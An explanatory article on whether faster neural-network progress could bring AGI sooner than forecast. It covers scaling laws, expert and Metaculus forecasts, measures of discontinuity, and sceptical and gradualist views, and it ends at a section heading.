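# Could faster progress in neural networks bring artificial general intelligence much sooner than expected?

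## What "much sooner than expected" means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled humans. There is no agreed test for it, and published forecasts of its arrival range from 2027 to the next century. Neural networks, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, are the leading candidates for reaching AGI, and the forecasts depend heavily on how quickly people think these networks will improve. They could improve faster than that, or a single discovery could suddenly lift them far above their past trend. Whether either event would bring AGI "much sooner than expected" depends on which forecasters one asks and exactly what they are predicting.

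### Neural networks, training and scaling

A neural network is a large mathematical function. It takes in numbers, which may stand for words, pixels or sounds, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and outputs other numbers. The multipliers are called parameters, and the largest systems have many billions of them. They start at random values, and a training program adjusts them automatically. The program measures how far the network's output is from the right answer on an example, then changes every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After an enormous number of these changes, the network also does well on examples that weren't used in training.

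Large language models, the networks that produce text, get the bulk of this training on one task. The network sees a stretch of text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and has to give a probability to each token that might come next. Researchers call this stage pretraining and the error on it the loss:

loss = the average of −log(probability that the model gave to the token that really came next)

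A model that gave probability 1/2 to every correct token would have a loss of about 0.69, using natural logarithms, and one that was certain of every correct token would have a loss of 0. The loss is also called log-perplexity. Perplexity is e raised to the loss. It is the number of equally likely options the model is in effect choosing between, which is 2 for the first model.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most other AI techniques only harness an intelligence that comes from this one process. The other techniques include reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for good results. Pachocki is chief scientist at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

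Scaling means improving a network with more computing power, more data and more parameters, while keeping broadly the same method. Researchers who trained networks of many sizes found that the loss falls along a smooth curve as these inputs grow. A scaling law is a formula for that curve, in its simplest form:

L(C) = L₀ + a · C^(−b)

Here C is the computing power used in training, L₀ is a floor that the loss cannot go below however much computing power is used, and a and b are constants that researchers fit to smaller training runs. Suppose, for illustration, that b is 0.05. Ten times the computing power then removes about 11% of the loss above the floor, and removing 11% of what remains takes another tenfold increase. A developer can train a few small models, fit the curve, and estimate the loss of a far larger model before paying to train it. A better method can shift the whole curve down,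 and a law fitted to the old method does not predict that shift.

A scaling law also doesn't predict which abilities come with a particular loss. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* summarises OpenAI's figures for its own models. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 on the company's main test set and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could usefully work through a problem in written steps, an ability that led to the later "reasoning" models. OpenAI saw powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics emerge below 0.8. The company had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year, and it began to get many solutions after it moved to a model at about 0.76. Pachocki stresses that none of this was obvious beforehand. He expects further abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does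 not know what they will be.

Ability can also rise while the loss stays the same. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric*, OpenAI concedes that reasoning in written steps makes a model more capable without lowering its perplexity. Nobody knows the lowest achievable loss, which is also a problem for forecasts. So a forecaster who knew next year's loss precisely would still have to guess whether the model could do enough to count as AGI.

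### Which AGI, and whose forecast

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz asks people who exchange predicted dates for advanced AI, "Time until what?" They may mean the time until a system has some set of capabilities, until AI has a visible effect on the physical world, or until human decisions no longer change the outcome. Even those who mean capabilities differ a good deal on the breadth, skill and price they require.

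The longest-running series of expert forecasts comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed published AI researchers since 2016. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) drew on 2,778 of them. AI Impacts asks some respondents when "high-level machine intelligence" will arrive, meaning that unaided machines outperform humans at every task, and asks others when every occupation could be fully automated. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that the 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance of the first by 2047 and of the second by 2116, assuming science continues undisrupted. The latest round dates from December 2024, although AI Impacts published it only in September 2026. The table below takes its figures for that round from *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio.

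A second source is a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record in forecasting. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's answers from April and May 2026. Its members forecast AGI indirectly, by giving the year in which more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100.

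Anthony (2020) posted the question *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public. A prediction market of the same name on Manifold copies the question and repeats some of its criteria. A single unified system must pass tests that include a two-hour conversation in text, images and sound with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine.

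| Who answered | What has to exist | Date for a 50% chance | When asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, in Portfolio's account | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans | 2042 | December 2024 |
| AI researchers, same survey | Machines able to take over every occupation | 2098 | December 2024 |
| Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | A system on the market that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | 2050, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
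| Superforecasters on the same panel | The same | 2047, if before 2100 | April–May 2026 |
| Metaculus forecasters | One system that passes the long conversation test and the other tests | October 2032 | July 2026 |

The 56-year gap between the first two rows is hard to defend. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job too, so the two dates should be close together. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey do not know why the gap is so large, though they think the definitions and wording contribute to it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, lists such framing effects among the well-documented biases of expert surveys, along with the risk that AI optimists are overrepresented among respondents. The 2042 figure is therefore uncertain. The trend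 toward earlier dates is clearer, since the same question gave 2061 in 2016, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

The panel's 2050 date also needs care because it is conditional. The median expert gives an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100, and 2050 is the midpoint only if that happens. On the same condition, there is a 25% chance before 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance by 2050 is nearer 40%, and interpolating between 2050 and 2065 puts an even overall chance around 2057 or 2058. This is rough arithmetic on the medians of separate answers, but it shows that quoting 2050 without the condition makes the experts sound more confident than they are.

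Metaculus forecasters' central date for AGI has changed little in the past year. In October 2025 it was June 2033, with a range from October 2028 to June 2045. It was September 2032 in the Longterm Wiki's March 2026 copy of the page, and October 2032 in Metaculus's list of questions in late July.

Looser definitions of AGI give earlier dates, some of them already past. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, a post on a widely read blog, defines AGI as AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gives it a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. The post gives only a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of those jobs within ten years of that point. In October 2026 the news outlet Cybernews polled 103 researchers, using a definition that required a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained human, including tasks unlike those in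 training. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said such a system already exists. The poll is small, but if about a fifth of those researchers think AGI already exists while others expect it in 2050, they are hardly disagreeing about technology alone.

The expected date also depends on who is asked. AI Impacts sent its latest survey to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and about 10% replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at these venues. In 25 interviews for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found that academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading companies. A survey that reached more company staff might well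 have produced earlier dates.

"Sooner than expected" therefore depends on whose forecast is used. If AGI arrived in 2028 and met each forecast's definition, it would be about four years early for Metaculus, fourteen for the researchers who forecast high-level machine intelligence and twenty-two for the expert panel. In November 2026 some forecasters moved their dates much earlier, including Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026). In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a system that can take over AI research from the best humans to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down.

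### Early, fast and sudden

An early arrival of AGI, fast progress and a jump in progress are three different things, but people often confuse them when arguing about the future of AI. AGI can come early without any change of pace if forecasters misjudged how far away it was or how steep the existing trend was. A jump can also bring AGI late, for example if research stalled for thirty years until a new method achieved it in one step in 2060. And progress can speed up a great deal without a jump.

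AI progress nearly reached the expert panel's median year-end forecast within three weeks of the survey's opening. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes at a given success rate. When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a time horizon of 3.1 hours. Progress was faster than the experts had expected, but this alone doesn't show whether it had sped up or whether they had underestimated a steady trend.

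AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, from about 2018, gives the most widely used way to measure a jump in progress. A discontinuity occurs when a particular advance pushes some measure of progress substantially above the level expected from the past trend. Its size is the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. In computer chess, for instance, AI Impacts finds a discontinuity in 2007 worth a bit over five years.

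Suppose a test score has long risen by 2 points a year, and then rises by 14 points in one year because of a new method. At the old rate, that gain would have taken seven years. It took one, so the discontinuity is six years.

The result depends on how one draws the trend, which AI Impacts leaves to judgement. Suppose a score goes 1, 2, 4, 8 in successive years and then reaches 64 the next year. If the trend is steady doubling, the last jump is two years more progress than expected, but if the trend is a straight line rising by the previous year's 4 points, it is thirteen years more. The choice of what to measure matters too. AI Impacts excludes measures that start from zero, because the first scooter of a given brand would trivially count as "infinitely" many years of progress in scooters of that brand. It also notes that nuclear weapons brought a sudden jump in explosive power per unit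 of mass, but not obviously in the cost of a given amount of destruction.

OpenAI's loss figures show how progress can speed up without a jump. The company published the log-perplexity of 13 models on the same text from its own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to these figures. The first falls by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and the second by about 0.156 a year since. A full year at the new rate would bring about seven years' worth of the old progress, the same ratio as in the test-score example. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) treats the same data as evidence that gains from pretraining have not levelled off. The improvement comes from a series of models and not from one advance, so it is a bend in the curve. The data cover only a short period, one company and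 one kind of text.

A lasting increase in the rate of progress can move the date of AGI more than a one-time jump. Suppose the test score is 40 in 2026 and AGI requires 100. At 2 points a year, AGI arrives in 2056. A one-time gain of 14 points in the first year, followed by a return to 2 points a year, moves the date to 2050. If the rate instead doubles to 4 points a year and stays there, AGI arrives in 2041 without any notable discontinuity. A jump brings AGI much closer only if it is very large, is followed by faster progress, or comes when little remains to be done.

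If AI systems improved AI research, and the resulting systems improved it further, each step might be only slightly quicker than the last. AI Impacts accepts that this would not strictly be a discontinuity, but says that if growth sped up enough, it would feel much like one to people living through it.

### Four views and the questions between them

There are roughly four views on whether AGI could arrive much sooner than forecast. Some researchers think current methods fall short of AGI and see no route to a sudden jump. Gradualists expect a somewhat weaker but already important system to come before each very powerful one, so AGI could arrive early but not without warning. Others think one idea is missing, and that whoever finds it could immediately apply it to the vast computing power that already exists. A fourth group thinks the jump could come from automated AI research, in which AI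 improves AI software and the better AI then makes further improvements.

The views can overlap, and four questions of fact do most of the work of dividing them:

- Do current systems lack something that scaling will not supply? Those who see no route and those who await a missing idea both answer yes, and differ over whether the gap is one discovery wide. In the Cybernews poll, according to Playtech, 52.4% of researchers thought that AGI needs a fundamental discovery, 19.4% that current methods suffice and 26.2% that they might.
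- How often does technical progress jump? If large jumps are rare in all technologies, the missing-idea view needs a reason why AI should be an exception.
- Is AI already speeding up AI research, and by enough for the process to feed itself? Of the 25 researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but they disagreed about when it might happen.
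- Would warning signs appear in time? Gradualism implies that they would, provided that people recognise the weaker systems for what they are. A jump from a missing idea might give none, and a fast enough loop of AI improving AI might give them only shortly before they stopped being useful.

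## The view that scaling current methods is not enough

Researchers who expect scaling to fall short of AGI name specific abilities that current systems lack, and they doubt that more computing power or data will provide them. If they are right, the date of AGI depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.

### Baumann's argument of 2018

Baumann's *Thoughts on short timelines* (2018) is an early full statement of this view. Responding to people who saw a 10% chance of AGI within ten years, he put the chance at 1–2% at most. By AGI he meant a system that can perform any intellectual task a human can.

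Baumann saw many ordinary research results but very few milestones on the way to general intelligence, and he thought that at that pace ten years would not be enough to reach it. A program that trained on one board game and then played many others well would have counted as a milestone.

AGI could still come within ten years if progress sped up sharply, so he also considered what might cause this. He ruled out self-improving AI because he thought it implausible that AI would greatly speed up research before it was highly intelligent. More money would help only a little, since AI already attracted a lot of excitement and talented researchers were probably the bottleneck. A sudden technical leap would also be unusual, because when people invest heavily in improving a quality that comes in degrees, such as the top speed of cars or the memory of computers, it tends to improve steadily.

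He thought a leap even less likely if intelligence is a collection of many separate skills. In that case, no single discovery could produce it, just as no single invention improves every part of a car. Researchers would have to make progress on many skills, and the slowest to develop would determine when general intelligence arrived.

Some people defended the 10% figure by arguing that nobody knows enough to go lower. Baumann replied that the same reasoning would give 10% to advanced nanotechnology, a nuclear catastrophe, a collapse of the financial system and many other dramatic events. With twenty such independent events, the chance of at least one within ten years would be 88%, but upheavals have been far rarer than that in history.

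The ten years run until late 2028, so nobody can score the forecast yet, but several of its premises have aged badly:

- Money did speed up the field. Baumann mentioned predictions that interest in AI was about to fall. By November 2025 Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, was speaking of AI investment on the scale of 1% of GDP.
- Computing power mattered more than he allowed. A reader named Matthew commented under the post that intelligence grows with computing power, and expected AI to pass many of the most impressive tests within a decade. His examples included high-school mathematics and news text that readers cannot tell from a journalist's. OpenAI's models have since moved on to open problems in mathematics.
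- AI systems now do some AI research without being AGI, so his reason for ruling out self-improvement on the way there is in dispute.

The evidence for the claim that intelligence is many skills is more mixed. Pretraining improved networks at almost everything at once, which counts against it. But companies now also write separate training exercises for separate skills, much as Baumann would have expected. His 1–2% estimate still looks too low today, because the range that Metaculus forecasters gave in October 2025 began before his ten years were up.

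### Who holds the view now

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, has argued for more than twenty years that neural networks alone are not enough. He wants to combine them with symbolic AI, in which people write the rules of reasoning as a computer program. He still held this view in November 2026, according to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026). He now also says that AI companies have been following his advice since late 2023 without admitting it. They surround a model with a "harness", an ordinary program that carries out the model's requests and manages its tools, permissions and memory.

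Infobae supports this with the code that Anthropic published by mistake in March 2026 for Claude Code, its programming assistant. The code ran to more than 500,000 lines, none of which were part of the model. Researchers at two universities estimated that 98.4% of it is infrastructure, or harness, around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out. This shows that harnesses are large, but not how much they contribute. A model's abilities lie mostly in its parameters, which aren't lines of code, and measuring the harness's contribution would require running the same model with and without it. If networks lacked only written rules, companies would already be supplying them, so that lack would be little reason to expect a long wait.

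Marcus also claims that industry leaders are starting to agree with him. In *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, written around March 2026, he quotes Altman, the head of OpenAI, as betting that researchers will find a new architecture as big an improvement as the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Altman's words don't quite support that headline. He expects a large gain from a new design and suggests using AI to look for it, which is different from conceding that AGI is impossible without one.

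Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, does not consider language models a viable path to human-level intelligence. He still held this view in September 2026, according to the French magazine Alliancy.

François Chollet's current view is less clear. He co-founded ARC Prize, which tests AI on unfamiliar puzzles. Afifi-Sabet (2026), in *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, repeated his old complaint that OpenAI set back progress toward AGI by five to ten years. The complaint implies that AGI would be closer if the industry had put less into language models, so Chollet was objecting to the industry's approach.

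Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he helped build the case for scaling as OpenAI's chief scientist. He now runs the company Safe Superintelligence. In the November 2025 interview with Patel, he divided recent history into an age of research from 2012 to 2020 and an age of scaling from 2020 to 2025. He said companies liked scaling because its predictable gains made it a low-risk investment. But he expects the data for pretraining to run out, and he doesn't believe that increasing scale a hundredfold would transform everything. He said the field was back in an age of research, "just with big computers". Marcus counted him among the doubters in 2026, but that is Marcus's description, not a new statement from Sutskever.

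To show that most of the field agrees with them, sceptics often cite a survey that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) conducted of its community for a report on the future of AI research. In the survey, 76% of respondents said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The Decoder reported this under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the question covered all current AI approaches.

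Of the 475 people in the sample, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation, 19% worked in corporate research and about 20% were students. TechSpot's *Most AI researchers doubt scaling current systems alone* applies the 76% to all 475, which is probably wrong. Respondents could choose their topics, and AAAI notes that just over 55% answered the questions on reasoning and 31% those on robots and other embodied AI. If a similar share answered the questions on AGI, the 76% is a share of roughly 150 to 260 people who were interested enough to respond.

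The survey is also old, since AAAI published it in March 2025, before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in early 2026. It is still good evidence that doubts about scaling were common among academics, and some of them went as far as Marcus. Of those who answered the question about reasoning, 61.8% thought symbolic techniques must make up at least half of any system that reasons like a human. But AAAI's question about scaling was not about when AGI would arrive.

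### What is said to be missing

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six gaps: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. IEEE's *Artificial general intelligence* names persistent memory, causal reasoning and continual learning as the abilities people most often say scaling leaves out. Both lists include continual learning. Five abilities come up most often in the arguments of the people above.

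**Continual learning** is lasting learning from experience after a system has been put to use. New employees become much more useful over their first six months as they learn the job, but a language model normally keeps the same parameters after its release. It can use its context, the text in front of it, but nothing it works out there changes the network. Making the network larger doesn't alter this. Training it further on each day's work can cause "catastrophic forgetting", in which new changes overwrite older skills.

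Sutskever thinks this gap has distorted the idea of AGI. He told Patel that a human knows far too little to count as a finished general intelligence and relies on learning things when they are needed. He imagines a superintelligent system as being like a very able 15-year-old, who knows little but can learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues that training by imitation can copy what people already know but cannot produce a system that keeps learning as people do. Pretraining is a form of imitation, since the network learns to predict what people wrote. If someone spends a year working out a new branch of mathematics, what they write at the end depends on how that work changed their brain. A network with fixed parameters could imitate this writing only by reproducing all those changes within its own calculations, in effect running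 a second learning process inside itself. Byrnes considers this unrealistic for learning on such a scale.

The argument is strong against pretraining alone but weaker against systems that also learn in other ways, such as reinforcement learning. Sutskever had heard that companies were already using more computing power for reinforcement learning than for pretraining. The argument also doesn't rule out a system whose developers keep updating its parameters while it works, if they can prevent the forgetting.

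**Sample efficiency** is how few examples or attempts a system needs to learn something. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, while a neural network needs far more practice. Scaling usually compensates for poor sample efficiency by supplying more examples, which doesn't work where examples are scarce.

One explanation is that evolution gave people a head start. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years, but not for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. Since people also learn those quickly and reliably, he infers that they have a better learning method.

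Part of that method may be a value function, which estimates how well things are going before the final result is known. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model may take thousands of steps toward a solution and learn nothing until a program grades the answer. A value function would give it feedback sooner, just as a chess player who loses a piece knows at once that something went wrong. Sutskever expects value functions to make training more efficient, but he thinks a model could learn the same things more slowly without them, and he regards the deeper problem as unsolved.

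**Lasting memory** means keeping particular facts and events and recalling them much later. It differs from continual learning because a person can remember a meeting without getting better at anything. In *Continual Learning*, chrhenning discusses a definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues, who compare AI with humans across a standard list of mental abilities. chrhenning puts progress on long-term memory storage at effectively zero.

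The reason is again that the parameters are fixed. A language model rebuilds facts from traces spread across the network rather than looking them up in a store, and no new traces form while it is in use. A longer context postpones the problem until the context fills up or the session ends. Developers can have the software around the model save notes to a file, which may be enough for many jobs. The dispute is over whether notes can replace what a person absorbs over years of work and could never fully write down.

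**Models of the physical world** let a person or a machine predict how things will behave and what an action will cause. *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, an article on a Vietnamese news site, sets out LeCun's comparison between a language model and a small child. A typical large model trains on about 20 trillion tokens, at roughly 3 bytes each:

20 × 10¹² tokens × 3 bytes ≈ 60 terabytes

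A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and about 2 megabytes of visual information reach the brain each second:

16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The article rounds this to nearly 100 terabytes. So the child has taken in at least as much data as the model through sight alone, and could also act in the world that data came from. LeCun concludes that more text cannot fill the gap, and that machines need to build "world models" by observing and interacting with their surroundings.

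The comparison is flawed because bytes are a poor measure of information. What a person sees changes little from one moment to the next, and children who are blind from birth still grow up intelligent. The comparison is also weak evidence against scaling in general, because a developer could train a much larger network on video. The embodied AI chapter of the AAAI report argues, however, that watching isn't enough, because a passive system usually learns which things tend to occur together, while one that acts can test what causes what. But the chapter also grants that a body is not strictly necessary for learning about causes, and finds no intrinsic obstacle to human-level robots.

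**Ideas outside the training distribution** are answers that don't resemble any of the cases a network learned from. Networks do well on new cases that are similar to their training data, but sceptics expect them to fail on problems that really differ from it. More data widens the range of cases covered, but on this view it doesn't teach a network to solve problems outside that range.

Sutskever told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compared two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who does nearly as well after 100 hours. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are an extreme version of the first. This could explain why models do so well on hard tests but, when asked to fix a bug, can introduce a second one, then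 bring back the original when asked to fix the second. Companies may widen this gap between test scores and practical performance by designing training exercises with the tests in mind.

Outsiders can't easily test the claim, since few people know what a company trained its models on. OpenAI's results on open mathematical problems count against the claim's strongest version, because nobody had published the answers.

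These five problems may really be one. Sutskever suspects that a single principle of learning explains people's efficiency and robustness, and says he has ideas about it that he can't discuss. If he is right, one discovery could close several gaps together. Baumann's view that progress will take slow work on many separate problems is more plausible if the gaps are unrelated.

### Multiplying the steps

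Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) made the sceptical case with a calculation. In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, they listed ten things that must all happen for AGI to arrive by then, and estimated the probability of each, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. They entered the paper in a contest whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%.

| Step, by 2043 | Probability, given the earlier steps | Running product |
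|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for a human's work | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry develops cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.7% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | 0.7% |
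| Wars do not derail it | 70% | 0.5% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.4% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.4% |

Only the first two rows concern missing abilities, and together they leave a 24% chance. The remaining rows, which cover cost, robots, factories and world events, lower it to about 0.4%. The standard is demanding because "transformative" AGI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, on a large scale and at human cost or less. AGI that does only intellectual work would need no robots, and an expensive version could exist well before the other conditions were met.

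The cost step lowers the overall probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, and that computer hardware was about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than a brain. They expect hardware to improve by no more than about a hundredfold in 15 years. They still give the step a 16% chance because AGI might need far less computing than a brain. Starting from a commonly quoted figure for the brain, about 10¹⁸ operations a second, would make the step considerably easier.

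A common objection is that the steps are correlated. Suppose there are five steps, each with a 50% chance. If they are independent, the chance of all five is about 3%. But suppose AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow, and every step has a 90% chance if it is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step still has a 50% chance overall, but the chance of all five is almost 30%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this. The chance that A and B both happen is the chance of A times the chance of B given A, however closely the two are connected. In the example, once one step has succeeded, the chance of the next rises from 50% to 82%. They say they adjusted their estimates this way and assumed faster factory building and cheaper chips in a world on course for AGI. They lowered some estimates because they expect AGI to make war and regulation more likely.

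So the method is sound, but people may not adjust the probabilities well enough. If the first two steps happen, AI that learns faster than humans will already exist. It is hard to imagine how much such AI would help with efficiency, robots and factories, so it is easy to adjust too little. Small errors also compound over ten steps. The average step needs a probability of about 79% to give a total of 10%, and about 93% to give a total of 50%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders themselves write that multiplying ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". The table is much more useful for finding where two people disagree than as a forecast.

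### From "a new method is needed" to "AGI is far off"

Even if scaling can't produce AGI, AGI could still arrive soon if researchers quickly find a new method and turn it into a working system. The list of missing abilities suggests that a new method is needed, but it gives almost no evidence of how long the search will take.

Several people agree that new methods are needed but don't think this will delay artificial general intelligence. Altman is betting on a new architecture and wants AI to help find it. Sutskever thinks that human-like learning is achievable because humans do it, and that his company has enough computing power to prove its ideas. *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a forum post, criticizes Hassabis for listing long-standing research problems and then expecting them to be solved soon. It suggests forecasting each problem separately and predicts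 that this would give later dates. That might correct for optimism, but it would also risk the errors that come from multiplying estimates for many steps.

Some sceptics admit that they can't say when the discovery will come. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* says that AGI is as far off as the solutions to its six problems, and that this time is hard to predict. The post by chrhenning goes further and says that the lack of continual learning makes AGI's arrival impossible to predict. But if the date is unpredictable, it could be early as well as late. Even Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, whose overall probability estimate is so low, think researchers will more likely than not invent the necessary algorithms by 2043.

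The second premise can matter more than the first. Suppose two forecasters both give a 20% chance that scaling is enough, and in that case a 50% chance of AGI within ten years. If a new method is needed, one gives it a 5% chance of producing AGI in that time and the other gives it 30%. Their overall estimates are then 14% and 34%, even though they agree about the limits of scaling. Choosing between the estimates requires evidence on how long new methods take to appear and mature. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disputes that the wait must be long.

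## The view that progress is gradual and weaker systems come first

Gradualists think that before anyone builds AGI, somebody will have built and sold a system that is almost as good. They disagree widely about when these systems will arrive.

### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano made the best-known case for this view in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*. He worked at OpenAI at the time and helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training technique that made ChatGPT possible. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from being one technology among many to transforming the world. In a fast takeoff, a small group makes a breakthrough and the world changes abruptly. In a slow takeoff, AI's effects build up across the whole economy. Christiano thought a slow takeoff was considerably more likely, and his argument runs as follows:

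1. Many people will be trying to build extremely powerful AI.
2. A slightly worse version of almost any technology is easier to build than the full version. It may be slower, less reliable, more expensive or less general, and its developers can often choose which of these weaknesses to accept.
3. Someone will therefore build the slightly worse version first.
4. AI that is slightly worse than extremely powerful AI is already enormously valuable, so people will use it widely and it will speed up economic growth.
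5. Extremely powerful AI will therefore arrive in a world that AI has already changed.

The first three steps fit most of the history of technology. Christiano thought nuclear weapons were probably the best counterexample, but their sudden jump in power had special physical causes. Nuclear reactions release vastly more energy per kilogram than chemical explosives, with nothing in between, and a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. The fourth step is more disputable because a slightly worse version of something can be useless.

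Christiano proposed a test to make the disagreement precise. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period. If output doubles in T years, the average annual growth is:

growth = 2^(1/T) − 1

Doubling an economy in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, and doubling it in one year requires 100%. The world economy now grows by roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Growth of 10%, 15%, 22% and 32% in successive years would be just enough to double it in four. If growth later reached 100%, this would count as a slow takeoff, although the world economy has never grown at anything like these rates.

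### Why gradual does not mean late

Christiano argued that a slower takeoff means faster progress. Suppose superintelligence, AI much better than humans at almost everything, arrives in 2035. If the takeoff is slow, AI must already be transforming the economy in the early 2030s, whereas with a fast takeoff, life in 2034 could still be fairly normal.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could suddenly become extremely powerful, called this way of putting it disingenuous in a written exchange with Christiano in 2021. He argued that the comparison works only if superintelligence arrives on the same date in both cases. But people who expect a fast takeoff often expect it sooner, because they think less work remains, while believers in a slow takeoff, he said, usually expected AI's large effects to come later, counting from 2021. Yudkowsky was right that the date isn't fixed, but his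 objection doesn't show that gradual progress must take a long time, because progress can be fast without sudden jumps.

Christiano himself now thinks superintelligence could arrive very soon. In November 2026 he told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that there was maybe a one-in-three chance of it within a year if developers did not slow down. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, the text of three lectures he gave that month, Christiano (2026) says that any number for the risk of an AI takeover is only a subjective opinion. His one-in-three estimate is presumably just as subjective.

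Christiano has mainly changed his view of the speed of progress. He is still happy with many of his old predictions, but says that things have moved "way faster than I anticipated", according to the interview extracts in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026). This was already true a year earlier, but two recent developments moved him further. AI systems now do well on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and METR and Anthropic found that the pace of AI progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled.

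BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that Christiano argued in his second lecture that AI had brought about more mathematical advances in October 2026 than were made in the previous decade. He asked what would happen if the same thing occurred in machine learning, the field that produces AI. He granted that machine learning is messier and depends more on scarce computing power, but it also gets far more money and attention.

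Christiano kept most of his picture of how AI develops. Apart from the timing, thezvi finds it remarkably close to what Christiano might have described in 2016. Christiano still reasons from trends. According to BetaKit, he looked at progress since 2018 and concluded that in another four years there could be billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything. A gradualist can also accept his reason for expecting a sudden acceleration, which is that as AI takes over more of AI research, the amount and quality of research labour rise quickly and speed up progress.

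His 2018 test works poorly for this short timeline. Suppose the economy keeps growing at 3% a year until superintelligence arrives in late 2027, and output then doubles in 2028. Output would have grown by only about 13% over the four years before 2028, so by his definition the takeoff would be fast. It would count as slow only if the economy took years to respond, perhaps because people first had to build factories and robots. The test measures how quickly the economy reacts as well as how quickly AI improves.

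Others take rapid progress seriously but are less certain that it is about to happen. In a separate post, thezvi puts the chance that AI able to take over AI research will arrive in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and worries that some people now treat full superintelligence that year as the baseline. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that the researcher Ege Erdil sees about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts it above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he expects the sort of intermediate systems that gradualists predict by 2027, with AI able to beat any video game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

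### Copying, cheap running and starting high

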